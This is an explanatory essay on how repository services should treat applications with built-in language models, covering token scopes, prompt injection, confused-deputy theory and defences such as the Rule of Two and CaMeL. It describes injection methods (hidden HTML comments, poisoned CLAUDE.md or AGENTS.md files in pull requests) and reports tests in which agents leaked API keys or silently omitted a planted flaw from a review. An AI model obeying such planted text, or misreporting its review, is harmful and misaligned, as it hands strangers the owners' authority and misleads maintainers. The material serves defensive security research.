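# Should a service that grants repository access treat an application with a built-in language model as untrusted?

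## What a repository service grants to an outside application

GitHub and GitLab host software repositories. A repository holds a project's source code, the history of every change to it, and the discussion around it. People outside the project can file issues, which report bugs or request features, and open pull requests, which propose changes for the maintainers to merge or reject. Both services also let outside applications read and change repositories, and many of those applications now contain a large language model (LLM), an AI system that takes in text and produces text.

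Suppose a small team installs an AI code reviewer. An administrator approves the access the vendor requests, and GitHub issues the reviewer a token, a credential that lets its holder act on the service within stated limits. A stranger then opens a pull request. The stranger can't change the team's code, read its private repositories or edit its issues, but the reviewer's token allows some of these actions. The reviewer also reads the title, description and changed files, all of which the stranger wrote. If a sentence in the description can change what the reviewer does next, the stranger has gained some use of the token that nobody on the team granted.

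This would pass GitHub's permission checks, because the token is valid and the reviewer stays within its permissions. Should the service rely on such an application to use its access as the installer intended, or treat it as untrusted? In security, treating the application as untrusted means that the repository has to stay safe whatever the application does. The answer matters more when the token can reach more, and GitHub has several kinds of token with very different limits.

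### How an application gets access

OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act on an account without sharing the password. On GitHub, an OAuth app acts as the user who authorised it and can reach everything that user can, limited only by scopes, which are named bundles of permissions. An app that works with issues or pull requests has to request the `repo` scope. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, `repo` grants read and write access to code in public and private repositories, and also covers collaborators, invitations, webhooks (automatic notices to other systems) and some organisation-level resources such as team memberships. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* states that an app's access to source code cannot be restricted to reading. As GitHub points out to developers, a code-review app that only needs to read private code therefore also gets the power to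 edit it and to change the repository's settings. Scopes never give an app more access than the user has, but the token stays active until someone revokes it, so an app that a developer tried once can still write to the code months later.

For most purposes GitHub recommends a different type of application, the GitHub App. It has separate read or write permissions for code, issues, pull requests, build statuses and so on. A GitHub App can manage issues without access to code, for example, and the AI reviewer might need only to read code and write to pull requests. The app's maker chooses these permissions, and the installer chooses only which repositories the app can work in.

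To start work, a GitHub App signs a request with its private key, and GitHub returns an installation token that expires after one hour. The request can limit the token to as many as 500 named repositories and a subset of the app's permissions. If it names neither, the token carries all the access that the app has in that installation. To handle a stranger's pull request, a careful vendor could request a token limited to that one repository and to pull requests, but this safeguard depends on the vendor's own code, whose trustworthiness is in question. The one-hour limit restricts a thief who has copied the token, but an application that still has its private key can request another. An instruction hidden in a pull request may also need only seconds to take effect.

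A GitHub App can also act for a particular user. GitHub issues it a user access token, which carries only the permissions that the user and the app both have. If the app has access to repositories A and B, and the user to B and C, the token can access only B. If the app can write to a repository that the user can only read, the token can only read it. The token lasts 8 hours by default and can be renewed with a refresh token that lasts six months. The app's developer can turn off expiry, though GitHub advises against it. Limiting the token to shared permissions is a sound rule for two parties, but a pull request from a stranger adds a third. The model reads the stranger's text, yet the token's permissions don't depend on the stranger's. Access-control theory calls a program in this position a confused deputy.

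A user can give an application access by generating a personal access token on a settings page and pasting it into the tool. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a classic token reaches all the user's personal repositories and every repository in the organisations that the user has access to. A fine-grained token is limited to one owner's resources and can be restricted to individual repositories and permissions, though it always includes read access to every public repository on GitHub. GitHub allows tokens that never expire unless an organisation or enterprise forbids them. Administrators can cap the lifetime at between 1 and 366 days, a control introduced in GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs* (2024). GitHub recommends GitHub Apps for long-lived integrations, but classic tokens remain in use because fine-grained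 tokens still can't do everything that classic ones can.

Some LLM applications run inside the repository's own automation, GitHub Actions, where a script called a workflow starts on an event such as a new pull request. At the start of each job in a workflow, GitHub creates an installation token named GITHUB_TOKEN, which reaches only the repository containing the workflow. The token expires when the job ends, after at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines or 24 on the team's own. Its permissions within the repository depend partly on the event that started the workflow. According to an older server edition of GitHub's *Automatic token authentication*, a pull request from a fork (an outsider's copy of the repository) ordinarily brings a read-only token. A workflow that starts on the event `pull_request_target`, however, gets read and write access even when the pull request comes from a public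 fork. Under that rule, a team that runs its AI reviewer on this event puts a write token in the same job as text from an outsider.

The remaining route starts in the developer's editor. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which an AI assistant finds and calls outside tools. GitHub maintains an MCP server for its own functions, such as fetching an issue, updating a project board or handing a task to GitHub's coding agent, Copilot. The server acts with the user's access, using either the OAuth scopes that the user approved at sign-in or the user's personal access token, and organisations can restrict both. The hosted version, which GitHub opened to everyone in September 2025 (GitHub, 2025), signs users in through OAuth with short-lived credentials that renew automatically. The version that runs on a developer's own machine uses a personal access token, and GitHub tells users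 to enable the permissions that they "feel comfortable granting your AI tools".

The permissions a user feels comfortable granting are a poor guide to what a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to this server with a classic token that carries the `repo` scope. The assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and it can use them on any repository that is open to the user. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools with access to that repository. With a classic token, the server hides any tool that the token's scopes don't cover, mainly to reduce clutter and failed calls (GitHub, 2026). With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's application programming interface (API) refuses any request the token doesn't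 allow. Security depends on this refusal, because it applies however the model came to make the request.

### How text becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text in a model's input data that the model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the application's owner or user. For example, a pull request description could contain an instruction for the AI reviewer to approve the change without comment, or to look up a configuration file and paste its contents into the review.

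This can work because the application sends the model its instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence. The reviewer's developer writes standing instructions, such as to look for bugs, be polite and use a certain format. When a pull request arrives, the application adds its title, description and changed lines to those instructions, and the model generates a continuation of the combined text. A database can keep a user's input separate from a query so that it never runs the input as a command, but an LLM has no such separation. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) observes that an LLM has no reliable mechanism for telling instructions from data. The developer can put markers around the stranger's text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but the model may not do so, because the markers and the warning are just more text in the same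 sequence.

The source of the text matters as much as how the model reads it. Nakibly and Babo contrast a GitHub project's README with its issues, pull requests and comments. The project's maintainers write the README, the introductory file on the front page, and visitors' AI agents read it. The maintainers' own agents read the issues, pull requests and comments, which anyone with an account can write. Those agents sort new issues, review pull requests, run commands in automated jobs and write code. They commonly hold a GitHub token, and many start work on events that any account can trigger, such as opening an issue.

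A maintainer who reads the page first may still miss the attack, because it can be hidden in an HTML comment, a note inside the source of a formatted text. GitHub's pages don't display these comments, but an agent that fetches the raw text receives them.

The effect of a successful injection depends on what the application lets the model do. If the reviewer's code only posts the model's output as a comment, the stranger can at most control the comment's text, which could include anything in the model's context that it can be made to repeat. If the model can call tools or run shell commands, the stranger may be able to change labels, alter files or read secrets from the job's environment.

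### Three links, and what the service sees of them

The stranger's sentence reaches the repository through transitive trust, which is trust that passes along a chain. GitHub trusts the application in that it carries out any request that has a valid token and stays within the token's permissions. The application trusts the model in that its code turns the model's output into comments, labels or commits. The model follows the text it is given, whoever wrote it. Neither GitHub nor the team decided to trust the stranger, yet his request can arrive at the API under the reviewer's name.

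GitHub issues the application's token, knows its permissions, and receives every request the application sends it, but sees far less of what passes between the application and the model. When the vendor hosts the reviewer, the prompt and the model's answer are on machines belonging to the vendor or the model's provider, and GitHub sees only the resulting request. GitHub can observe more when the application runs as a GitHub Actions job on GitHub's own runners, because GitHub controls the machine that executes the code, though the model usually runs elsewhere. With the hosted MCP server, GitHub receives each tool call, but the conversation that led to it stays with the user's assistant.

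GitHub stores the pull request, has a record that its author can't write to the repository, and can log that the reviewing application fetched it. It can't establish from this that the pull request's text caused a later request. An approving comment comes with the same token, in the same form, from the same application, whether it follows an honest review or the pull request's author dictated it. Any rule that the service enforces therefore has to rely on what the service can observe, which is who wrote the text, what the application read, and what the application is now requesting.

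The kind of token also determines which account appears as the author of a commit. An installation token identifies the app's own bot account, so a team that finds a strange commit knows which application made it. An OAuth token, as GitHub explains, identifies the app as the user who authorised it. If an injected instruction steers that app, the commit carries the name of a developer who may not have known about it.

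### Three reasons to distrust an application

People who call an application untrusted may be worried about different things. The vendor may be malicious and have built the application to steal code. The vendor may be honest but breached, so that an intruder holds its tokens or private key. Or the vendor may be honest and its systems intact, but outside text steers the application into misusing its access.

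Defences against one of these can be useless against another. Checking a vendor's reputation before installing its application helps against a malicious vendor, and somewhat against a careless one that is likely to suffer a breach. Short token lifetimes limit what an intruder can do with a copied token, although an intruder who steals the private key can request new tokens until the vendor replaces the key. Neither precaution protects against the steered application, because no credential has leaked and the vendor has done nothing wrong. The attacker needs only a GitHub account and a request worded to steer the application.

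Older threat models for repositories focus on breaches. *GitHub Repositories Threat Model* (Martin, 2024) lists nine kinds of attacker, including one who has compromised a third-party GitHub application and one who has exploited a misconfigured or vulnerable enterprise application. Someone who merely writes a persuasive pull request fits neither description well. Martin also says that the customer's organisation has no control over a token once it exists and has access. This is too strong for GitHub today, because an administrator can remove repositories from an app's installation, and owners can review and revoke fine-grained personal tokens. But it is a fair warning about what the vendor does with a token between those interventions.

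Steering is harder to fix in an application with a built-in LLM than input-handling flaws are in other software. An LLM mixes instructions and data as part of its normal operation, and no vendor has a patch that removes this. Any program that reads strangers' input can have a flaw that lets the input take control, and nobody considers every image viewer hostile for that reason. When a crafted image crashes a viewer, the developer can stop that attack by finding and fixing the faulty lines of code.

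A better objection is that the steered application is the mildest of the three cases. An intruder with the vendor's private key can use every permission in the grant. Someone who injects an instruction gets only what the application's code allows the model to do, which for a well-built reviewer might be a single comment. This is true, and it gives vendors a strong reason to build applications that way. But it helps GitHub only a little, because GitHub can't see from outside whether a reviewer passes the model's output through a strict filter or straight into a shell. Unless GitHub has some way to check, it can be certain only of the limit that the token sets.

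### Least privilege and assumed compromise

In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Tokens that expire apply the same principle to how long access lasts. For the AI reviewer, least privilege means permission to read one repository and write to its pull requests for the few minutes a review takes.

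The rule is harder to follow with an LLM application than with most software, because the application's tasks keep changing. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, an assistant that summarises issues one day has to repair a failing build the next, which means writing code, and after that it may need another repository. A single grant that covers all of these tasks gives the assistant more access than any one of them needs. If the grant is narrow, the assistant has to keep asking for more access, and users tend to approve broad requests so that they can get on with their work.

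Assumed compromise is the practice of designing a system as if an attacker already controlled a given component. The designer plans for what happens when the model obeys a bad instruction, however likely that is. Parkinson and colleagues trust the component that issues credentials, the checks at the resource itself, the stored policies and the log. The components they treat as potentially adversarial are the model, the part of the agent that chooses its actions, everything the model reads, and the servers that supply its tools. In the case of the stranger's pull request, GitHub's token issuing and API checks would be trusted and the whole reviewer would be untrusted, however good its vendor. Their paper is a proposal with an open research agenda, so it can't show how well a system designed this way would work in practice.

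Assuming that an application is compromised can call for safeguards that least privilege does not. A coding assistant that repairs builds needs to write code, so least privilege allows it write access. An attacker who steered the assistant could use that access to push a back door into the main branch, so the safeguard has to come from outside the application. To prevent unauthorised changes from any source, Martin recommends that the main branch accept only pull requests reviewed by at least one employee, preferably two. Under this rule, the assistant can still repair builds. A steered assistant could propose a back door but couldn't merge it alone, provided it can neither disable the rule nor supply the approval itself.

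## The argument from access-control theory

Access-control theory is the study of who may do what on a shared computer system. Long before applications had built-in language models, researchers in the field described the AI reviewer's problem, in which a program with legitimate permissions acts on a request from someone who lacks them, and every check passes. They explained how this happens and gave a test for when a program stops being reliable.

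### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on the use of language features in a SYSX file, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learnt the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write to SYSX.

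According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources. It was meant to use the customer's own access for the debugging file and Tymshare's licence for the statistics. When it asked the operating system to open a file, it could not specify which authority it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

Checks inside the compiler wouldn't have helped much. The compiler couldn't reject every file in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory, and a list of sensitive files would have needed an update whenever someone added one. Tymshare introduced a system call that let the compiler choose which authority to use for each request, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his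 debugging file, and the compiler would use it to write to that file. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

A triage bot, an LLM application that reads and labels new issues, is in much the same position as the compiler. It works for the maintainers with their token, and it handles text from strangers. But Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to the bot. A compiler's programmer can write one line of code that uses the customer's capability and another that uses Tymshare's. A model generates its next action from the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's issue together, and its output doesn't reliably show which of them led to the action.

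### Permission and authority

In his 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, Mark Miller gives a more general account of what Tymshare's customer had gained. He separates permission, which is a direct right of access, from authority, which covers every effect that someone can cause, including effects caused through others. In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to write to a computer's password file, but Alice does, and Bob may talk to her. She writes whatever he asks her to, so Bob has authority to write to the file.

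The stranger is in Bob's position. He is allowed to open an issue, the triage bot is allowed to write to the repository, and the bot follows instructions written in the issue. GitHub records the two permissions, but no permissions table includes the bot's behaviour.

Miller compares several ways to work out what Bob could reach. Looking up his current permissions is trivial but unsafe, because it misses indirect access. Calculating his eventual authority exactly is intractable, because it depends on what every program between him and the file will do. An analyst can instead calculate a bound, a set that is certain to contain everything Bob could reach and may contain more. The easiest bound uses only the structure of permissions and assumes that any program might pass on whatever access it has. A tighter bound also takes into account how some of the programs are known to behave. In Miller's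 notation,

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

where EA is eventual authority, BA is the behaviour-based bound and TA is the bound from the topology, or structure, of permissions alone. Both bounds are safe, but TA leads the analyst to reject many harmless arrangements. Miller's definitions were informal, and Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal ones.

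The stranger's TA contains everything the bot's token allows. BA may be far smaller, but only someone who knows the bot's code can calculate it. GitHub checks each request with the trivial lookup, which shows that the bot has permission but not whose wishes it is carrying out.

Miller finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority. A team that considers only permission will find that strangers have almost none, and will overlook the authority they can obtain through the bot. A narrow token helps on either reading, since nobody can use the bot to do something the bot can't do.

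### What the bot has read

Miller's analysis shows that the bot might pass its access on to a stranger. A rule that Kenneth Biba set out in 1977 identifies the moment when a system should start to assume so. It gives an integrity level to each subject, meaning an active program, and to each object, such as a file. The level expresses how far others may rely on that subject or object to be free of improper changes. Under the low-water-mark rule, a subject's level falls to that of the lowest-integrity object it has read. In the notation of lecture slides from Purdue University, after subject s observes object o,

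i(s) becomes min(i(s), i(o)).

The subject may then modify only objects at or below its own level.

Suppose the team gives level 2 to the main branch and to its own instructions, level 1 to labels, which only team members may set, and level 0 to issues and comments, which anyone may write. The triage bot starts at level 2.

| What the bot reads | The bot's level afterwards | What it may then change |
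| --- | --- | --- |
| The team's instructions (level 2) | min(2, 2) = 2 | Code, labels, comments |
| The contributor guide on the main branch (level 2) | min(2, 2) = 2 | Code, labels, comments |
| A stranger's public issue (level 0) | min(2, 0) = 0 | Comments |
| The contributor guide again (level 2) | min(0, 2) = 0 | Comments |

After the bot reads the issue, it can change only what the stranger could have changed from his own account, so he gains nothing by steering it, however good his prompt injection is. Reading the maintainers' guide again doesn't restore the bot's level, because the stranger's text may still be influencing the bot.

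On this argument, the service has no more reason to distrust the bot than any other application from the same vendor until the bot reads text by outsiders. After that, the bot is untrusted. A bot that reads only text by a company's own employees never becomes untrusted in this way. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, proposed almost the same rule in an online exchange with Baibhav Bista. He said that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls that approach "attractively simple".

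It also stops the bot in the table from doing its only job, because the bot can no longer set a label on an issue after reading it. To restore the bot's level, the team has to restart it with an empty context. Any notes the bot saved from the earlier session are also level 0, so reading them lowers its level again.

Biba described other policies that avoid this. Under strict integrity, a subject may not read anything below its own level, so a level-2 triage bot would never see a public issue. Under the ring policy, subjects may read anything and keep their level. According to the Purdue slides, the intuition is that the system trusts subjects to process their inputs correctly. GitHub's installation tokens resemble the ring policy, since a token keeps the same permissions after the bot reads a hostile issue. That is reasonable for a program whose input handling someone can check and repair,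 but much less so for a language model.

A service that wanted to apply the low-water mark could do so only approximately. GitHub can record that a bot fetched an issue, but not that it also read a hostile web page, so the level it calculated might be too high. (GitHub uses a related method, integrity filtering, on its own agents.)

### The argument in numbered premises

Put together, the theory supports this argument:

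1. The application has permissions that an outsider lacks.
2. The application's model reads text that the outsider wrote.
3. That text can steer the model's output, and nobody can reliably prevent it.
4. The model's output determines how the application uses its permissions.
5. The service can't tell from outside how tightly the application's own code limits that use.
6. Therefore, once the model has read outsider text, the service can't rely on the application to use its permissions as the installer intended, and has to treat it as untrusted.

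**The application has permissions that an outsider lacks.** This is true of most useful applications. An exception is a bot that only reads one public repository and posts ordinary comments, since the author of an issue can already do both. By controlling the bot, he would gain only the use of its name, which might make his comment seem more credible than it should.

The installer's approval of these permissions does not necessarily settle the matter. Tymshare approved the compiler's licence too, and Hardy traces the fault to that approval, because the code that wrote debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. An installer who approves a triage bot sees a list of permissions, but not whose text will be able to make the bot use them. Agreeing that the bot may edit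 issues does not mean agreeing that a stranger may edit them through the bot.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, similarly says that a valid credential gives an agent access to a system but does not establish which actions the organisation has authorised. In its example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody gave it the task of making a new contract.

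An owner who understands the risk may reasonably accept it for his own repository. His consent bears on who should answer for the damage, but it doesn't make the bot harder to manipulate.

**The model reads text that the outsider wrote.** The installer can limit this by setting the triage bot to run only on issues from team members, and the argument no longer applies if that keeps out all outsider text. But such text can still reach the bot indirectly. An employee may paste a customer's email into an issue, or the bot may open the documentation of a software package that a stranger maintains. A team that relies on this exemption has to know where all of the bot's input comes from.

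**Text that the model reads can steer it, and nobody can reliably prevent this.** The argument depends mostly on this premise. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, supports it by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a vulnerable site runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping a visitor's input separate from the command, but a language model has no such separation between data and instructions. Developers can put markers around the data, train the model to prioritise instructions over data, or try to detect attacks, but in David C's view these are all attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that doesn't contain it.

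David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be repaired, whereas a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could change how its compiler opened files, but a service that suspended an LLM application until its vendor fixed prompt injection might wait forever. Still, services have dealt for decades with the fact that any application can be breached, and one that already designed for the compromise of every application would need no new principle for those with a language model.

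David C argues from how models work that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, though he doesn't claim that it can't be. In a November 2025 post in his series *Prompt injection*, Willison describes tests in which 14 researchers bypassed 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks.

The premise holds even if most attacks fail, because a stranger can keep trying. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, p is 0.01, and the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts works is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a hundred strange issues might attract attention. David C recommends logging because failed tool calls can reveal an attacker who is still refining his text. But the calculation helps to explain why Willison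 (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is unimpressed by products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security.

The model's output determines how the application uses its permissions, unless ordinary code between the model and the token leaves it little influence. For example, two triage bots might hold the same token, which can edit issues and write code. The label bot shows the model a new issue and asks for one of five labels, and its code discards any answer that isn't on the list. The shell bot lets the model run commands on a machine where the token is available, so that the model can reproduce the bugs people report.

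David C judges such cases by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools. With the label bot's tools, a stranger could only choose one of five labels for his own issue. With the shell bot's tools, he would have a terminal and the team's token, so he could push code, or copy private files and send them elsewhere. The two bots have the same permissions and the same TA, but the behaviour-based bound on the stranger's authority is far smaller for the label bot than for the shell bot.

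Even the label bot carries two risks. If one of the labels starts an automated job, the stranger can start that job. If the model's context also contains private text, public labels can leak it. A choice among five labels carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so in principle 56 issues are enough to leak a 128-bit key. The team can prevent both problems by keeping secrets out of the context and letting nothing important depend on a label. With those precautions, the label bot is a fair counterexample to the claim that every LLM application is dangerous once it has read outsider text.

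**The service can't tell from outside how tightly the application's code limits the model.** GitHub receives the same valid request whether the label bot or the shell bot sent it. In Miller's account, a platform by definition handles only permissions. The programs that run on it can set further limits through their own behaviour, but counting those limits requires knowing that behaviour. A service without this knowledge can use only TA, which treats the label bot as if it were the shell bot.

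That is hard on careful vendors, but they can partly avoid this by requesting less access. If the service offered a token that could only set labels, the label bot would work as well as before, and the service could rely on the limit without reading the vendor's code.

The conclusion is that the safety of the main branch shouldn't rely on the triage bot, which is narrower than a ban on LLM applications. Miller prefers the word "rely" to "trust" because whether one component is vulnerable to another is a fact about the system, whatever anyone feels about the vendor. OpenAI's guide has a useful measure for this, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something independent has to decide. In its example, a coding agent is asked to fix a bug in a repository that contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable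 a security test. Repository policies block both changes. Like the assistant that repairs builds, the agent can propose code but can't merge it.

### Two working rules

Few installers will work through the premises for every application. Willison and Meta have each proposed a shorter test. Both tests follow from the argument, because an application that passes either one lacks a condition that an attack needs.

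Willison's argument concerns theft. For a stranger to steal private code through a bot, the bot must be able to access the code, read text the stranger wrote and send information out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. If an installer removes any one of the three capabilities, the theft fails. Willison's examples include GitHub's MCP server, which could read a stranger's public issue, open private repositories and create a pull request that exposed what it found there. Vendors usually fix reported cases by blocking the route by which the data got out. They can't do this for users who combine tools from several makers, so Willison advises those users to avoid combining all three capabilities.

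The trifecta leaves sabotage uncovered. A triage bot whose token reaches only one public repository has no private data to lose. It passes the test, and a stranger could still use it to put a back door into code that thousands of people install. Willison acknowledged this gap when he welcomed Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which addresses it by including changes as well as leaks. Under Meta's rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

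- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without human approval or some other reliable check. Meta presents the rule as provisional until research produces a dependable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

A triage bot might read public issues, have access to private code and be able to write to both repositories. Its team could restrict it to issues from members, as Meta suggests for an internal coding agent that accepts only data from approved authors. The team could remove the bot's access to the private repository and anything else that matters, or have a maintainer confirm each change. Starting a new session with a fresh context also resets the count of these three capabilities, much as restarting a subject restores its level under Biba's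 rule.

The rule depends on what counts as sensitive. Meta's diagram originally marked each pair of properties as "safe". Willison objected that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any system that matters to the user's security, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". On his reading, the main branch of a popular public project is sensitive, so the bot with the public token correctly fails the test. But an installer who takes "sensitive" to mean "private" will approve the bot.

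A count of properties also can't measure degree. The label bot and the shell bot both read strangers' issues, hold a token for the main branch, and change state, so a strict count puts them in the same class.

Meta warns that human approval can also fail because a user may confirm a request without reading it. Meta also excludes less serious outcomes, such as misinformation in an agent's response. This exclusion matters for an AI code reviewer because a maintainer may merge a harmful pull request when a steered reviewer reports no problems, even though the reviewer itself has changed nothing in the repository.

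### Could a well-built application earn trust?

The label bot is safe because it does so little. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, aims for the same kind of safety in agents that carry out longer tasks. It is the strongest case that an LLM application can deserve trust after reading hostile text. David C counts it among the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design. Willison described it as a long-awaited exception to the "alarmingly little progress" he had seen in two and a half years.

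CaMeL divides the work between two models. One reads the user's request, but not the outside text, and writes a short program of the steps to take. The other reads the outside text and extracts values from it, but can't call any tools. A conventional interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each action.

Suppose the team asks for each new issue to be assigned to the maintainer of the affected component. The first model writes a program that fetches the issue, gets the component's name from the second model, looks up the maintainer in a file on the main branch and assigns the issue. If the issue contains an instruction to push code, only the second model receives it. That model can't push code, and the program has no step that does. As with the label bot, the stranger can still cause a wrong value, here the component name, and so a wrong assignment,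 but he can't make the program do anything other than assign the issue.

CaMeL works best when someone can plan the steps before reading the text. A coding agent that repairs reported bugs has to let the report influence the code it writes. CaMeL can record that this code derives from a stranger's issue, and a policy can stop the agent from merging it, but deciding whether the code is safe still takes a review.

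A vendor that builds its application this way has a good answer to the fourth premise, since the stranger's text no longer determines how the application uses its permissions. The fifth premise still stands, because GitHub would see the same valid requests whether or not a vendor that claims to run CaMeL actually does. An auditor could inspect the code, but the vendor could deploy something else the next day. Years of harmless requests wouldn't settle the matter either, because the shell bot's requests are also harmless until someone attacks it.

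The service could verify the design by running the interpreter and holding the token itself, so that the vendor's models could only propose programs and extract values. Miller describes this kind of shift between levels, in which limits that programs at one level impose through their behaviour become permissions that the next platform up enforces. Because the service would enforce the limits with its own interpreter and policies, it would know that they applied and could treat both models as untrusted.

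That would make the service's task harder. Someone would have to write policies that fit thousands of different repositories, and a mistake in the interpreter could expose all of them at once. Miller calls a platform a central point of failure for every program that runs on it, and he sees keeping the platform small and clean as the main protection.

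## Controlled tests of prompt injection against repository agents

Access-control theory explains what can happen when a stranger's text steers a model, but not how often the text succeeds. Researchers measure this by hiding an instruction in an agent's input and counting how often the agent carries it out. Their results range from no successes to success on almost every try. Much of that variation comes from whether they tested a model alone, a defence added to a model, or a complete application running on GitHub.

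### Live workflows in throwaway repositories

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested complete applications. For each run, its software creates a new public repository, installs an AI workflow in it, opens a pull request or issue that contains the attack, and waits for GitHub to run the workflow. It then inspects the result and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for every model call, so they put no outside project at risk.

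The researchers tested five workflows built on agents from four providers: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini, and Cline, an open-source coding agent. On GitHub, they kept the published configurations except for the event that starts Google's example workflow. They changed it from `pull_request`, which gives pull requests from forks no access to the repository's secrets, to `pull_request_target`, which does. Google documents the second option with a security warning. Their thefts of the Gemini API key therefore depend on a riskier set-up than the default.

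The attacker in these tests has no write access and knows no secrets, but can open pull requests and issues and post comments. Nobody approves the workflow before it starts. GitHub lets maintainers require such approval for outside contributors, and a maintainer who withholds it stops every attack in the study. Withholding it also prevents the automatic review of the contributor's pull request, so the researchers treat a workflow that needs approval as a different kind of service.

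The eleven attacks aim to steal a credential, get a bad change past the reviewer, discover private information, or run up the owner's bill. The researchers matched the attacks to suitable workflows, which gave 23 combinations, and 15 of these succeeded with at least one model. They ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result. A program used GitHub's API to check for successes that left a trace in the repository, such as a credential in a comment. Deciding whether a review had missed a planted flaw took judgement, so a language model scored those cases and the researchers checked every score.

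In this study, a leaked credential counts as a successful attack regardless of what the attacker could do with it. A workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN expires when its job ends and is ordinarily read-only for pull requests from forks, so some of these thefts would gain an attacker little. A stolen API key, however, keeps working until its owner replaces it.

### Two routes to the same model

The attacks reached the model through the text of a pull request or issue, or through a configuration file such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, in which maintainers explain a project's conventions to coding agents. The application presents this file to the model as instructions from the repository's owner. But a workflow that checks out a pull request gets the pull request's version of the file. A stranger can therefore add or edit the file in an unmerged contribution, and the agent reviewing it receives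 the stranger's text as the owner's instructions.

For each model, the table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded. It leaves out the attack on the owner's bill and the tests on Cline.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Configuration file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
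| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every injection in pull requests and issues, but seven followed the injected instructions in both configuration files. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the injections. They were the newest models tested from their makers, but the newest Gemini followed both files, so a maintainer can't count on the next release to resist this kind of attack. The researchers don't claim a trend, because they tried only two such attacks per model.

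Each comparison kept the model, workflow and instruction the same and changed only where the instruction arrived. Among the seven models that followed configuration files, the instruction worked in the file but failed in pull request text in 10 of 14 comparisons. For example, an instruction to reveal the Gemini API key failed in every run when it was in the pull request's description and worked in every run when it was in the file.

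Three of the configuration-file attacks, one each for Claude, Codex and Gemini, needed no dangerous tool. In the test on Claude, a pull request added a security check with a subtle flaw, and its configuration file contained a note to the reviewer that another team was responsible for flaws of this kind. Claude commented on other things in its review but did not mention the flaw. It reported the flaw in a comparison run without the file.

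The model can refuse an instruction in a pull request description, but it is the application that gives a file from a stranger's branch the owner's authority, before the model generates anything. In Biba's terms, the application has given a level-2 label to a level-0 file. A model may still refuse a suspicious instruction, as the two resistant models did for reasons that can't be determined from the study, but its input doesn't show that a stranger wrote the file.

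This part of the problem resembles Tymshare's compiler more than David C's "inherently confusable deputy". A vendor could remove the false authority by loading configuration only from the main branch, without any advance in language models. It would still have to keep its list of configuration files up to date. During the study, providers added custom commands and tools that agents also load from a repository, and the researchers name these as untested candidates for the same attack.

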